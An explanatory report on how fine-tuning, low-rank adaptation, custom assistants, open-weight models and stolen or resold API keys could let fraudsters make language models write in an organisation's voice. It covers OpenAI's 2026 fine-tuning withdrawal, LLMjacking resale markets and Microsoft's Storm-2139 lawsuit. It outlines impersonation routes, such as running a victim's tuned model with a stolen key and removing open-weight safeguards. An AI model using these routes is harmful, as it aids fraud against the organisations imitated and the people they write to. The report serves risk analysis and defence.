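# Fine-tuning and API access as routes for misusing language models to imitate organisations

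## What can a user change through fine-tuning, a custom assistant or an API key?

Users can adapt a language model to write the way a particular organisation writes. A bank or a town council can get a model to produce letters in its own tone and on its own template, with its own reference numbers in the right places. It might do this by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on chosen examples. It might also set up a custom assistant, which is a provider's model packaged with saved instructions and files, or use an API key, a secret string that lets the organisation's own software send requests to the model. Most of this is ordinary office work, but a fraudster posing as the bank can use the same methods. How much the fraudster gains depends on what each method changes.

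The differences are easier to see in a harmless case, such as a town library that wants its notices about overdue books, closures and opening hours written in its house style. The library's rules are to use short sentences, put the day before the month, avoid the word "fine" and end each notice with the branch's telephone number.

### What a language model does

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the computation again, so it generates a notice one token at a time.

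The probabilities come from a neural network, a very large web of simple processing units. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network and adjusts the weights whenever its predictions are wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A shorter stage, post-training, then adapts the model for use, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer. After that the weights normally stay fixed, and typing a request into a chat window does not change them.

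A model's output depends on its weights and its input, and a user can change either. A change to the input lasts only while the text stays there, whereas changing the weights means training, which produces a different model.

### Changing the input

The simplest method is in-context prompting, in which the clerk pastes the style sheet and four old notices above the request. The model computes its probabilities from all the text it is given, so the new notice tends to match the tone of the old ones, and a template gives the model a layout to copy. Its facts come from pre-training and the pasted text. If neither includes the new Sunday hours, the notice will leave them out or, worse, give made-up ones.

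A model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, limits how much example material a user can give it. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025), a position paper about the imitation of individual writers, points out that growing context windows leave room for more writing samples and more background about the writer and reader. Users who could once supply only a couple of examples can now supply a large collection of documents.

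Retrieval automates the pasting. The library keeps its documents in a searchable store, and software finds the passages relevant to each request and adds them to the input. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) built a typical version for an experiment on questions about recent events, described in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*. They cut Wikipedia articles into overlapping chunks and turned each chunk into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. For each question, the system fetched the twenty closest chunks, re-ranked them with a second model, and placed the best four before the question.

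Retrieval helps most with facts. When the library changes its Sunday hours, somebody edits one file and the next notice is right. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that knowledge held in a model's weights is expensive to update and hard to trace back to a source. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, calls retrieval the default for companies whose models must answer questions about private documents, but warns that it moves the reliability problem to the search step. If the search turns up last year's holiday timetable, the model will quote it.

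Retrieval can also help a model imitate an organisation's style, because the store may hold old notices as well as timetables. Iofinova and her co-authors describe an earlier system that attached a person's past writing to each prompt, just as a user might paste in examples, and the output came closer to that person's phrasing.

A custom assistant, such as one of OpenAI's custom GPTs, saves the clerk from setting all this up every morning. The library writes its instructions once, uploads the style sheet and the timetable, and names the assistant. Staff then open it and type "closure, Friday, boiler repair". The assistant uses the same model as everybody else, with the same weights. The saved instructions govern tone and format as a typed prompt would, and the uploaded files supply facts as retrieval would. The assistant's advantages are convenience and consistency, since twelve members of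 staff can use the same instructions without having to know them.

### Changing the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the library collects requests paired with the notices its staff wrote in response, then trains an existing model further on these pairs. OpenAI's developer guide *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the result as a model that "more reliably produces your desired style and content". The uses it recommends include generating text in a specific format and correcting a model that keeps failing to follow instructions. The second use suggests a weakness of prompting, which is that the model sometimes ignores an instruction.

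Training adjusts the weights to make a single quantity as small as possible. Write $x$ for the request, $y$ for the example answer, $y_t$ for its token number $t$, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before that one, and $\theta$ for all the weights together. The quantity, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)}\ \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

The loss is the sum, over every token in the example answers, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token the staff wrote. The less probable the token, the more it adds, and a token with probability 1 adds nothing. For example, suppose the library always writes "bring back" where the model tends to write "return". If the model gives "bring" a probability of 0.02, the token adds about 3.9 to the loss. Training adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and once the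 probability of "bring" has risen to 0.6, the same token adds only about 0.5. One pass through all the examples is an epoch, and a training run usually takes several.

The fine-tuning formula raises the probability of whatever the examples contain, whether style or fact. The features of a house style appear in every example, so every example shifts the weights in the same direction, while a fact such as the date of one boiler repair appears only once. This is probably part of the reason the model learns style quickly.

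OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts as few as ten examples, and the company reports improvements with 50 to 100, though the number varies a lot with the task. Too much training on too few examples causes overfitting, where the model memorises the examples instead of learning what they have in common. A model trained to write notices, for example, might keep announcing a boiler repair that appeared in its training examples.

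After successful training, the library no longer needs to include the style sheet in each request, and the tone and layout vary less from one notice to the next.

### Low-rank adaptation

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory, and it leaves the user with a second model as large as the first. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, found a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation. A model stores most of its weights in big rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. The method freezes each chosen matrix $W$ and trains a small correction to it:

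$$W' = W + BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The product $BA$ has the same shape as $W$, so it can be added to $W$. The user keeps $r$, the rank of the correction, small.

For example, a 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 entries. With rank 8, $B$ and $A$ each hold 4096 × 8 = 32,768 numbers, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% of the number in the full matrix.

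The correction is limited to changes that eight directions can describe. Hu and colleagues hypothesised that adapting a trained model to a new task needs only a simple change of this kind. Their tests supported this, with low-rank adaptation doing about as well as full fine-tuning on the models they tried, and sometimes better. $B$ starts at zero, so training begins from the unaltered model. After training, the user can permanently add $BA$ to $W$, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

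The user can also keep the correction as a separate small file. For GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, this cut the stored result of a fine-tuning run from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions, including the base model they share, would take about 354 gigabytes, against 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. A county with forty libraries could keep one model and swap in a small file for each library's house style, and someone who wants to write in the voice of forty different organisations could do the same.

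### Why manner comes more easily than facts

Fine-tuning a model on the library's whole archive works badly as a way to teach it the opening hours along with the tone, and several experiments show why.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) sorted simple factual questions by whether a Google model could already answer them, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell nearly linearly, and each unfamiliar fact lowered accuracy by about as much as each familiar one raised it. When the team trained the model only on unfamiliar facts until it had learned them all, it scored 56% on questions it had reliably answered correctly before. When they stopped training early, before it had learned most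 of the new facts, it still scored 96%.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on newer open models and more cleanly separated learning the answer format from learning new facts. They trained on 8,000 familiar and 8,000 unfamiliar facts, then tested on familiar facts left out of the training. Within one or two epochs, the model had learned the question-and-answer format and got 93% of the test questions right. As it then began to learn the unfamiliar facts, that score fell by about 15 points. When the team trained without the unfamiliar facts, the score did not fall.

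In another test, even more relevant to house style, the researchers let training change only the attention layers, which relate tokens to one another, and froze the rest of the network. The model still learned the format, scoring 95% on the familiar training questions, but it learned only 1% of the new facts. So a model can learn a way of answering while learning next to no new information, at least when it is as plain as a question-and-answer format. A library's tone is subtler, and the experiment did not measure tone. However, *Gradual Learning* (2024) cites earlier work which found that fine-tuning mostly teaches the style of the examples and little of their factual content.

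Fine-tuning can still teach facts. Kaplan's model learned 95% of the new ones when all its weights were trained. But it also lost some of what it already knew, and this seems to happen because similar facts interfere with each other. The model began to make mistakes about real cities when the new facts concerned made-up places with city-like names, but it forgot almost nothing when they concerned random strings of characters, even after a million of them. A library's facts are full of streets, authors and surnames, which resemble names the model already knows, so learning them could cause the same kind of forgetting.

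Some methods reduce this forgetting. Kaplan and colleagues added a penalty that keeps the model's output close to that of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss from 15 points to about 2, and the model still learned the new facts almost as well as before. Low-rank adaptation caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning. *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (2025) reports that training on many varied rephrasings helps a model learn new material with less forgetting. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that mixing old facts back in helps only partly, and suggests that forgetting may explain why people seldom use fine-tuning to add knowledge.

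Yang and colleagues compared the methods using more than 10,000 four-option questions, on which guessing would score 25%. The questions were about events in 2024, all of which happened after the three models' training data ended.

| Method | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Unaltered model | 28–33% |
| Fine-tuning on the raw text of the articles | 32–39% |
| Retrieval | 65–75% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs | 81–88% |

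A careful statistician might not read the last row as a refutation of everything above it, although it looks like one, because those models were not writing anything.

The researchers had fitted these models with a component that only picks one of four options, and had trained them on questions drawn from the same events as the test. A high score under those conditions is weak evidence that a model can write a notice with the right date in it. The first three rows are a safer guide, and there raw text barely helped while retrieval more than doubled accuracy. All these experiments used small or older models, so the exact figures may not hold for the largest models of late 2026.

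For the library, the practical approach is to combine the methods, using fine-tuning or instructions to set the voice and a file to provide the opening hours. Likewise, an impostor can train a model to write like an organisation, but a correct invoice number has to come from a document the impostor already holds.

### What an API key is, and who holds the weights

An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Each request includes an API key, which the provider uses to identify the account and bill it. With a key, the library's loans system can find 300 overdue books in the middle of the night and request a notice for each, without a clerk typing into a chat window.

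An API key lets a user automate requests, send them in volume and control the instructions that the software sends, but the key itself doesn't change how the model writes. Fine-tuning requires a separate permission. Bengio and colleagues treat the two as different levels of access, in a range that runs from using a model only inside an app, to sending it requests by API, to fine-tuning it by API, to downloading the weights. A provider can grant one level and refuse the next. OpenAI, for example, has closed its fine-tuning platform to new users while it winds the service down. A provider that does offer fine-tuning runs the training on its own machines and keeps the resulting weights, and the customer gets a name to use when calling the new model.

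A closed model's weights stay with its developer, while anybody can download an open-weight model and run or fine-tune it without the developer's involvement. Iofinova and colleagues point out that small open-weight models need only a good consumer graphics card. Running its own model appeals to the library because borrowers' names never leave the building, but it also means that no provider sees the training examples or the output. Bengio and colleagues add that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards more easily, and that the developer can't recall copies after release. They estimate that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open ones in early 2026.

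### Uplift, and the comparison that matters

Whether any of this helps an impostor depends on its uplift, which is how much a tool improves an attacker's results compared with the best alternative the attacker already has. Organisations use the term differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) finds that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, that the UK's AI Security Institute ties it to misuse, and that OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model. The guidelines avoid the term because it presumes an improvement that may not be there, and advise researchers to state which system they tested, on what outcome, for which people, and compared with what.

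The last item decides most arguments about customised models. A fine-tuned model will nearly always look impressive beside the same model with a one-line request, but nobody who wanted a good imitation would stop at one line. Two comparisons are worth making. One sets the customised model against the same model with a good prompt, including examples and retrieved documents, and so isolates what the customisation adds. The other sets it against a skilled human writer, which is what fraudsters had before language models. If $R$ is the result that matters, say the share of recipients who take a message for genuine and act on it, then

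$$\text{uplift} = R_{\text{customised}} - \max(R_{\text{prompted}},\ R_{\text{human}})$$

with the same time and money behind each term. The result can be zero or negative. The condition about time and money matters because a person who has read a dozen of the library's notices can write a convincing thirteenth by hand, but will not write 300 of them before breakfast.

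## Who can still customise a model, and which routes need no provider?

OpenAI used to sell fine-tuning as a self-serve product, so customers could upload examples and start a training run without talking to anybody. It withdrew the product in stages during 2026. A town library that decided in December 2026 to fine-tune a model on its old notices would have to use another company's similar product, or download an open-weight model and train it on its own computer.

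### OpenAI's withdrawal

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On 2 July it did the same for those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers were due to lose access to new training jobs on 6 January 2027, a date OpenAI's page still gave in mid-November. The company has since brought it forward to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from a small trade site that quotes OpenAI's notice.

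Customers can keep using a tuned model until OpenAI retires the base model they trained it from. For supervised fine-tuning, which suits a house style, OpenAI most recently offered GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, all from April 2025. It also offered reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini. In this method, a grading program scores the model's answers and training favours answers that score highly. The Decoder's *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1* reported that only verified organisations could use it.

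OpenAI has been retiring the base models too, so the full timetable has five dates.

| Date | What ends at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New training by organisations that had never fine-tuned |
| 2 July 2026 | New training by organisations with no use of a tuned model in the past 60 days |
| 23 October 2026 | Use of tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini models |
| 15 December 2026 (previously 6 January 2027) | All new self-serve training |
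| 14 January 2027 | Use of tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini models |

A customer who trains GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore have about a month to use the result. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity to customers who need a retired model for longer, but they have to arrange this with its sales team. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) points out that customers will have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. It adds that OpenAI gave three months' notice of the January shutdown instead of the six months required by its policy, and did not explain the short notice.

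OpenAI said it was ending fine-tuning because customers need it less, and did not give misuse as a reason. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes the company's email to developers. It says that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than older ones, and that prompting is "now cheaper and faster". This was a change from a 2025 report for businesses, in which OpenAI compared an ordinary GPT model to a shop-bought suit and a fine-tuned one to a tailored suit.

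Developers disagree about whether prompting can replace fine-tuning. Rinat Abdullin, a consultant whom Sawers quotes, thinks fine-tuning works but is too slow, expensive and risky compared with the alternatives. Laurie Voss of the software company Arize sees a split between a few firms that are training models more than ever and everybody else, who are working on the prompts, tools and tests around a model. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer objects that prompts and retrieval could not keep a fictional character's personality consistent, while a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 could.

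A character's personality is similar to an organisation's voice, so the complaint deserves some weight, though it is one person's experience. Iofinova and colleagues also cite two earlier projects in which fine-tuning imitated individual writers better than retrieval did. Those projects used models from 2024 or before, while OpenAI's claim concerns the models of 2026, so the projects' findings and OpenAI's claim could both be right.

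### What other companies still offer

Microsoft sells many of OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and sets its own timetable for them. In February 2026 it extended the period in which existing customers could fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that hundreds of customers had run trillions of tokens through fine-tuned versions of the two models.

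In May 2026 Microsoft's list of models available for supervised fine-tuning included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, Meta's Llama, Microsoft's own Phi, three models from the French company Mistral and one from NTT of Japan. Microsoft names "style and tone" among the uses of fine-tuning. A customer needs an Azure subscription, which is free to open, and a suitable role within the account. The roles let a company control which of its staff may train a model and which may deploy it, but they do little to establish who the company is. The library could probably have fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through Microsoft in the same month that OpenAI closed its own fine-tuning service to new customers.

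Sawers reports that Google and Amazon also still offered managed fine-tuning in May 2026, Google for its Gemini models and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude. Both aim the service at enterprise customers. That may put off a small-time fraudster, who would have to pass for a business, but fraudsters who imitate organisations already do this.

Some of the models on Microsoft's list, including Llama and Phi, are open-weight. Microsoft can refuse to train one of those for a customer, but the customer can download the same model and train it elsewhere.

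### Custom assistants for people who do not program

Building a custom assistant is much easier than fine-tuning a model because it requires no code or paired training examples. On 26 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company shut down the Assistants API, which programmers used to build assistants into their own software, and moved its functions to a newer API. On 30 November it also closed Agent Builder. It directs Agent Builder's users either to a toolkit for programmers or to Workspace Agents, which run inside ChatGPT and can be used by people who can't program.

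These products run on current models, while OpenAI's fine-tuning customers ended up with base models more than a year old. For most of 2026, a customer could either give instructions to a new model or fine-tune an older one. If OpenAI is right about how well its new models follow instructions, a custom assistant already gives a clerk or an impostor most of what the library would have paid for in fine-tuning.

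The provider can still inspect the assistant's instructions and files if it becomes suspicious, because it stores them on its own machines. A provider that hosts fine-tuning can also inspect the training examples, which the customer has to submit, and OpenAI runs safety checks on the finished model as well.

### Fine-tuning without a provider

People can train open-weight models at home largely because of techniques that save memory. A model with 8 billion weights, at two bytes per weight, takes up 16 gigabytes, roughly the memory of a good gaming graphics card. Quantisation stores each weight less precisely, in half a byte, which reduces the total to 4 gigabytes but loses some accuracy.

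Training a model takes more memory than running it, because the software must also store data on how each weight it adjusts should change. In ordinary fine-tuning, this data can take up several times as much memory as the model. Low-rank adaptation stores it only for the small set of weights it adds, so the whole job can fit on one graphics card.

Fine-tuning costs little. Iofinova and colleagues report that in the two projects on imitating individual writers, training took a few hours on a graphics card that cost about $1,200 in early 2025. A user without such a card could rent one cheaply, or use a quantised model on a free cloud service. Running the finished model is even easier. In the team's test, an 8-billion-weight Llama model on a laptop costing about $2,500 produced 16 tokens a second, or a 200-word email in around 20 seconds. At that rate, the library's 300 overdue notices would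 take an hour and forty minutes, with no provider fee.

The remaining barrier is skill, since somebody has to prepare the examples and get the software working. Iofinova and her co-authors expect technically able fraudsters to manage this at scale, and private individuals acting out of spite to manage it for one or two victims.

Strictly speaking, rented hardware also involves a provider, but a company that rents out graphics cards sells computing time rather than a model. It knows who paid and for how many hours, but does not normally read the training examples or the letters the model produces. Users who train and run a model on their own card deal with neither a model provider nor a hardware provider.

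### Why local use is hard to audit

Iofinova and colleagues base their concern on the absence of a provider, since an audit needs someone who can see the activity. Perhaps the distributor could control who gets the weights. Hugging Face, the main public site for open models, lets a developer require registration or approval before a download, but people can post copies and fine-tuned versions of the model without the same conditions. Iofinova and colleagues want distributors to enforce the original conditions on these too, using software that checks how similar two models are. They also suggest altering the weights very slightly in each downloaded copy, so that investigators could trace an unauthorised copy to its source. They call their proposals somewhat speculative. Neither could affect copies that people have already downloaded.

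An investigator might instead try to work backwards from a suspicious letter to the model that wrote it. Fine-tuning makes this harder because it is meant to change how the model writes. People who tune the same model on different writers also get different output, so nobody can keep a catalogue of what each model's text looks like. And most emails are too short for statistical tests to reveal much.

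The argument is convincing about how little outsiders can see. It doesn't show how much fraud goes on out of sight, and *It's Time to Act*, a position paper, does not try to count cases. Its conclusion also depends on how much providers use their better view. Iofinova and colleagues put four requests for damaging or fraudulent letters to three hosted models and two open-weight ones, and judged that only Claude had meaningful safeguards against them. This suggests that an impostor who stayed with a hosted model in early 2025 would often have met no resistance. But four requests is a very small test, and the companies have since replaced all three hosted models.

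### Does it matter that open models are behind?

An impostor who avoids providers has to accept a weaker model. Bengio and colleagues' estimate of a gap of less than a year applies to the best open models. The gap is wider for someone working at home, because the strongest open models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Even at half a byte each, 500 billion weights take up 250 gigabytes, far more than the memory of any gaming card. A home user must either rent a group of data-centre cards or use a smaller, less capable model.

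This gap probably matters little for a single letter. Researchers measure it mainly on hard tasks such as mathematics, programming and long stretches of independent work, and a closure notice or a payment reminder is easier than these. A small model that can write a passable letter will still be able to do so as the largest models improve. The 8-billion-weight Llama model in the laptop test dates from 2024, and Iofinova and colleagues already considered tuned versions of it good enough at imitating individual writers to cause concern. Their evidence comes from personal emails. An organisation's formal documents may be harder to imitate, although their repetitiveness should help.

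The lag probably matters more for tasks beyond drafting the letter. A stronger model should be better at answering a wary recipient over several exchanges, reconciling a long, untidy file of documents, or writing in a language that small models handle badly. An impostor who needs those abilities has a reason to stay with a hosted service.

Open models compare better with the models that customers can fine-tune through a provider than with hosted models in general. By December 2026 GPT-4.1, the strongest model that OpenAI let ordinary customers tune for style, was twenty months old. If open models trail the best hosted models by less than a year, the best open ones are now probably better starting points than GPT-4.1. Somebody willing to rent the hardware would lose the convenience of OpenAI's service, but perhaps no quality.

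### What restricting a hosted service can achieve

Closing a fine-tuning service disadvantages an impostor only to the extent that the service was better than the best remaining option. When OpenAI stopped taking new fine-tuning customers, impostors could still use its newer models with a good prompt, the fine-tuning services at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, or any open-weight model on the internet. For writing a letter in an organisation's voice, the difference looks small and may be zero. OpenAI did not present the closure as a safety measure, but a provider that closed its service to stop impersonation could expect little more effect.

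A restriction would achieve more while the closed model can do something that no open model can. It would also achieve more if the large providers acted together, because a customer refused by one can currently try another. Even then, anyone with a graphics card and enough time could still customise an open-weight model.

Restricting hosted fine-tuning can also deprive providers of evidence. A fraudster who uses a hosted service has to open an account, supply a means of payment and upload a file of another organisation's letters. If the provider closes the service and the fraudster moves to a home computer, the provider no longer gets any of this evidence, and the fake letters may be just as good. A provider willing to examine what customers upload may therefore do more against impersonation by keeping fine-tuning open than by ending it.

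## What does a stolen or resold API key give an attacker?

Anyone who holds a working API key can pass for the customer it belongs to. If a thief copies a library's key and uses it or sells it, the library pays for the requests, and the provider's records show them under the library's name. The key may also give access to someone the provider has banned. If its permissions are broad enough, it may let the holder use the customised models and files in the library's account.

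### Someone else's money and name

Free use of the model matters least to an attacker who only wants letters. Suppose a provider charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. A fraudster who wants 10,000 letters of 400 tokens each, and includes 20,000 tokens of examples in every prompt, would pay $400 for input and $40 for output. That $440 is small for a fraud on this scale, and an open-weight model could cost even less.

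A stolen key saves attackers much more money if they run models around the clock. The security company Bitsight found that an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen keys (Pogorelec, 2026, *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*).

A letter writer benefits more from the account being in the victim's name. Kirk (2026), in *Inside the underground market for AI access*, an article from the identity company Okta, warns that investigators find it much harder to trace an attack made with a stolen AI account. Microsoft's procedure for its Azure OpenAI Service shows why. According to Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), the company stores requests and output for up to 30 days, its staff may review what its software flags, and it emails the customer if they confirm abuse. When the key is stolen, that email goes to the library, which knows nothing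 about the letters but may learn of the theft from the warning.

Resold access hides the buyer from the provider, but the reseller can still see them. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that resellers may read their customers' sessions and collect sensitive information. A fraudster who pastes a bank's letters into such a service could be giving another criminal a copy. Resellers may also pass requests to a worse model than they advertised.

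Resold access also reaches people whom providers exclude. Kirk notes that people in China cannot use the leading American models directly, and thinks it "highly probable" that some get round the restriction this way. Someone banned by a provider could do the same. For these buyers a stolen key does add capability, because their legal alternative is a different and perhaps weaker model. The difference between models hardly matters for writing one short letter, though.

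### The organisation's own model and files

A stolen or resold key is most useful to an impostor when the account already holds a model fine-tuned on the target's writing. If a library has trained a model on its own notices, for example, someone with a key that can access the model can generate new notices in the library's style without preparing examples or paying for training. The provider's screening of training data would not prevent this, because the library had every right to upload its own notices.

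Stored files could be just as valuable, since even a well-tuned model needs documents to get names and reference numbers right. The library's training examples are real notices, and its retrieval store may contain current records. An attacker with access to one account could therefore get both the library's writing style and the details needed for a convincing notice.

How much of this a key allows depends on the provider and the customer's settings. Microsoft explains in its complaint that API keys authorise requests to a tier of Azure's interfaces that includes fine-tuning and file uploads as well as ordinary requests to models. The thief could use the tuned model only until somebody cancelled the key, because the provider keeps the weights, but a few hours would be enough to produce a large stock of letters.

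No one has publicly documented a case of a thief using a stolen key to write with the victim's own tuned model. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because victims usually discover a theft from an enormous bill, and generating 50 letters would hardly change the bill. The recipients of those letters would also have no reason to suspect that the victim's model wrote them.

An attacker who wants to get into a custom assistant may find a stolen login more useful than an API key. A session token is a piece of data that keeps a user signed in to a website, so a thief who copies one may be able to see whatever the user sees, probably including saved assistants and old conversations. In August 2026, somebody released data from 5,871 infected computers on the messaging service Telegram. According to Kirk, Okta analysed the data and found thousands of unexpired session tokens for big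 technology and AI companies, but only dozens of valid API keys.

The number of tuned models at risk is probably falling as OpenAI retires its own tuned models. A customer who no longer uses a tuned model could remove the risk sooner by deleting it and its training files.

### Storm-2139

The best-documented case of stolen model access involved images rather than letters. In July 2024 Microsoft's staff found that somebody was using a customer's key to make sexualised pictures of celebrities. They cancelled the key, but more stolen keys soon appeared on an anonymous message board, according to an account Microsoft published in May 2025. The company calls the group responsible Storm-2139.

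Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (February 2025), it named four defendants, whom it placed in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the software; providers, who adapted it and sold access; and users, who made the pictures.

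In its amended complaint, Microsoft accuses the group of stealing keys from several of its customers, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft says the customers had left the keys exposed on a public platform, though it admits that it does not know how the group got all of them. The group used the keys to make thousands of harmful images, many of them sexual images of real people who had not consented. Microsoft also alleges that the defendants wanted to avoid paying for the service.

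Seven of the people in the complaint are unnamed users. Microsoft accuses four of them of making abusive images, while the other three got into the service but do not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Microsoft does not allege that anybody wrote fraudulent letters, posed as one of the customers, or used a customer's tuned models or files. The case is therefore good evidence that people can build a business on other people's keys, but it provides little evidence about imitation.

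The court issued a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. Masada wrote in *Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content* that Microsoft also expected the website to provide evidence about who ran the operation and how it made money. Some members of the group soon emailed Microsoft's lawyers to accuse other members, and others posted the lawyers' personal details online. Microsoft says these emails helped it name defendants, and it began preparing referrals to criminal investigators in several countries.

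Microsoft says in *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a history of its operations, that it cut off the group's revenue. That is its own assessment, and the complaint's claims are allegations. Law360's case entry, *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024), shows no final judgment.

Microsoft says the group used the stolen keys until September 2024 and would have continued if the company had not cancelled and replaced them, three months before it went to court. The lawsuit was aimed at the business, which could have started again with new keys. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Takes Legal Action Against AI “Hacking as a Service” Scheme*, called the lawsuit a positive move but was not sure it would matter in the end. The trade in stolen access has continued without Storm-2139.

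### The resale market

Security companies call the theft of model access LLMjacking. In *LLMjacking*, an article from the security company Sysdig, Morin (2026) dates the practice to May 2024 and says it had become a commercial trade by early 2026. Attackers who lack the skill to break into an account can now buy access instead.

Morin's main example is a campaign that two Pillar Security researchers, Cohen and Fogel (2026), uncovered and describe in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*. Its operators searched for poorly protected AI systems, checked which ones worked, and sold access through an online marketplace. The marketplace offered models from more than 30 providers at discounts of 40% to 60%. Between December 2025 and January 2026, Pillar recorded 35,000 attack sessions on its decoy systems, an average of 972 a day. This count doesn't show how many victims there were, because it only covers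 activity on the decoys.

The owners of most of the attacked systems had left them open to the internet without a password, so the attackers often needed no stolen key. Similarly, if a library runs a tuned open-weight model on its own computer and staff leave it exposed, a stranger can use it for free to write in the library's voice.

Pillar also saw a separate campaign against servers that connect models to files, databases and other internal systems. By late January, this campaign made up 60% of the attack traffic. Intruders may find the documents they need to imitate the owner through these servers. Cohen and Fogel warn that intruders could reach customer information and past conversations, but do not report that anyone had used such material for impersonation.

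By September 2026 Okta was seeing bigger discounts, sometimes 70% to 90%. Kirk found that some sellers take over real accounts, while others register large numbers of fake ones to collect the free credit that providers give to new customers and start-ups. One service that relied on $100 credits from Amazon had nearly 900 active users. At a company that offered free trials of an AI video product, Okta logged more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts in a month from 251 internet addresses. So the provider sometimes bears the cost of resold access, rather than a customer whose account was stolen.

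Unit 42 studied resellers called transfer stations, many of which advertise on Chinese-language shopping sites. It attributes their growth to high prices and regional restrictions, and says many customers are software developers looking for a bargain. A transfer station can handle tens of millions of requests a day. In some cases Unit 42 investigated, thieves had added a stolen credential to a transfer station within minutes, and the charges reached nearly $1 million before anybody stopped them. Kirk also mentions a loss of nearly $1 million, and the two companies may be describing the same incident.

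The newest large study is Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published in November. According to David's summary of it in *LLMjacking* (2026), some victims' charges exceeded $100,000 in a day, and some reached $1 million in total. One reseller charged about $60 a month for "unlimited" use, which Google believes was possible only because it ran on stolen keys. An attacker supplying that reseller made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, according to Heaton's *Someone will pay $60 a month for your AI key* (2026).

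Most of these companies sell protection against the thefts they describe, and they see the worst cases because victims call them in. Their reports are good evidence that the trade exists and can ruin a small firm's budget, but they do not establish how large the trade is or what share of buyers are fraudsters.

### Protecting keys and accounts

The usual protections work best against resellers, who need to make many requests, and are less effective against an impostor who wants only a few hundred good letters.

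Narrow permissions are the most direct protection for a tuned model. The library can give its loans system a key that lets it use the model to write notices, but not read training files or start new training. A thief who steals the key can't open the files, but can still call the tuned model because the loans system needs that access.

A stolen key can do much more harm if it has broad permissions. 三村 (2026), in *AWSの漏洩したアクセスキーを悪用しAmazon Bedrockを不正利用 AIモデル料金を被害者負担にする「LLMjacking」*, reports a case from the research team FortiGuard Labs in which an attacker used a long-lived Amazon key with full administrator rights to run paid models at the owner's expense. Such rights also cover the rest of the owner's cloud account.

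Kirk also recommends restricting a key to a known range of internet addresses, so that it fails anywhere else. This makes the key nearly worthless to a reseller, but it does not stop an intruder who is working from one of the library's computers.

Short-lived credentials replace a permanent key with one that expires, perhaps after an hour, so old leaks, such as a key left in a file last year, become harmless. Unit 42 recommends them, and Microsoft advises customers to move to its login system for serious work or to replace their keys regularly. But an impostor could still write every letter needed before the credential expired. The attacker in Google's case averaged more than 62,000 requests an hour, and a small fraction of that speed would be enough. Malware on a staff computer could also steal each new credential as it arrives.

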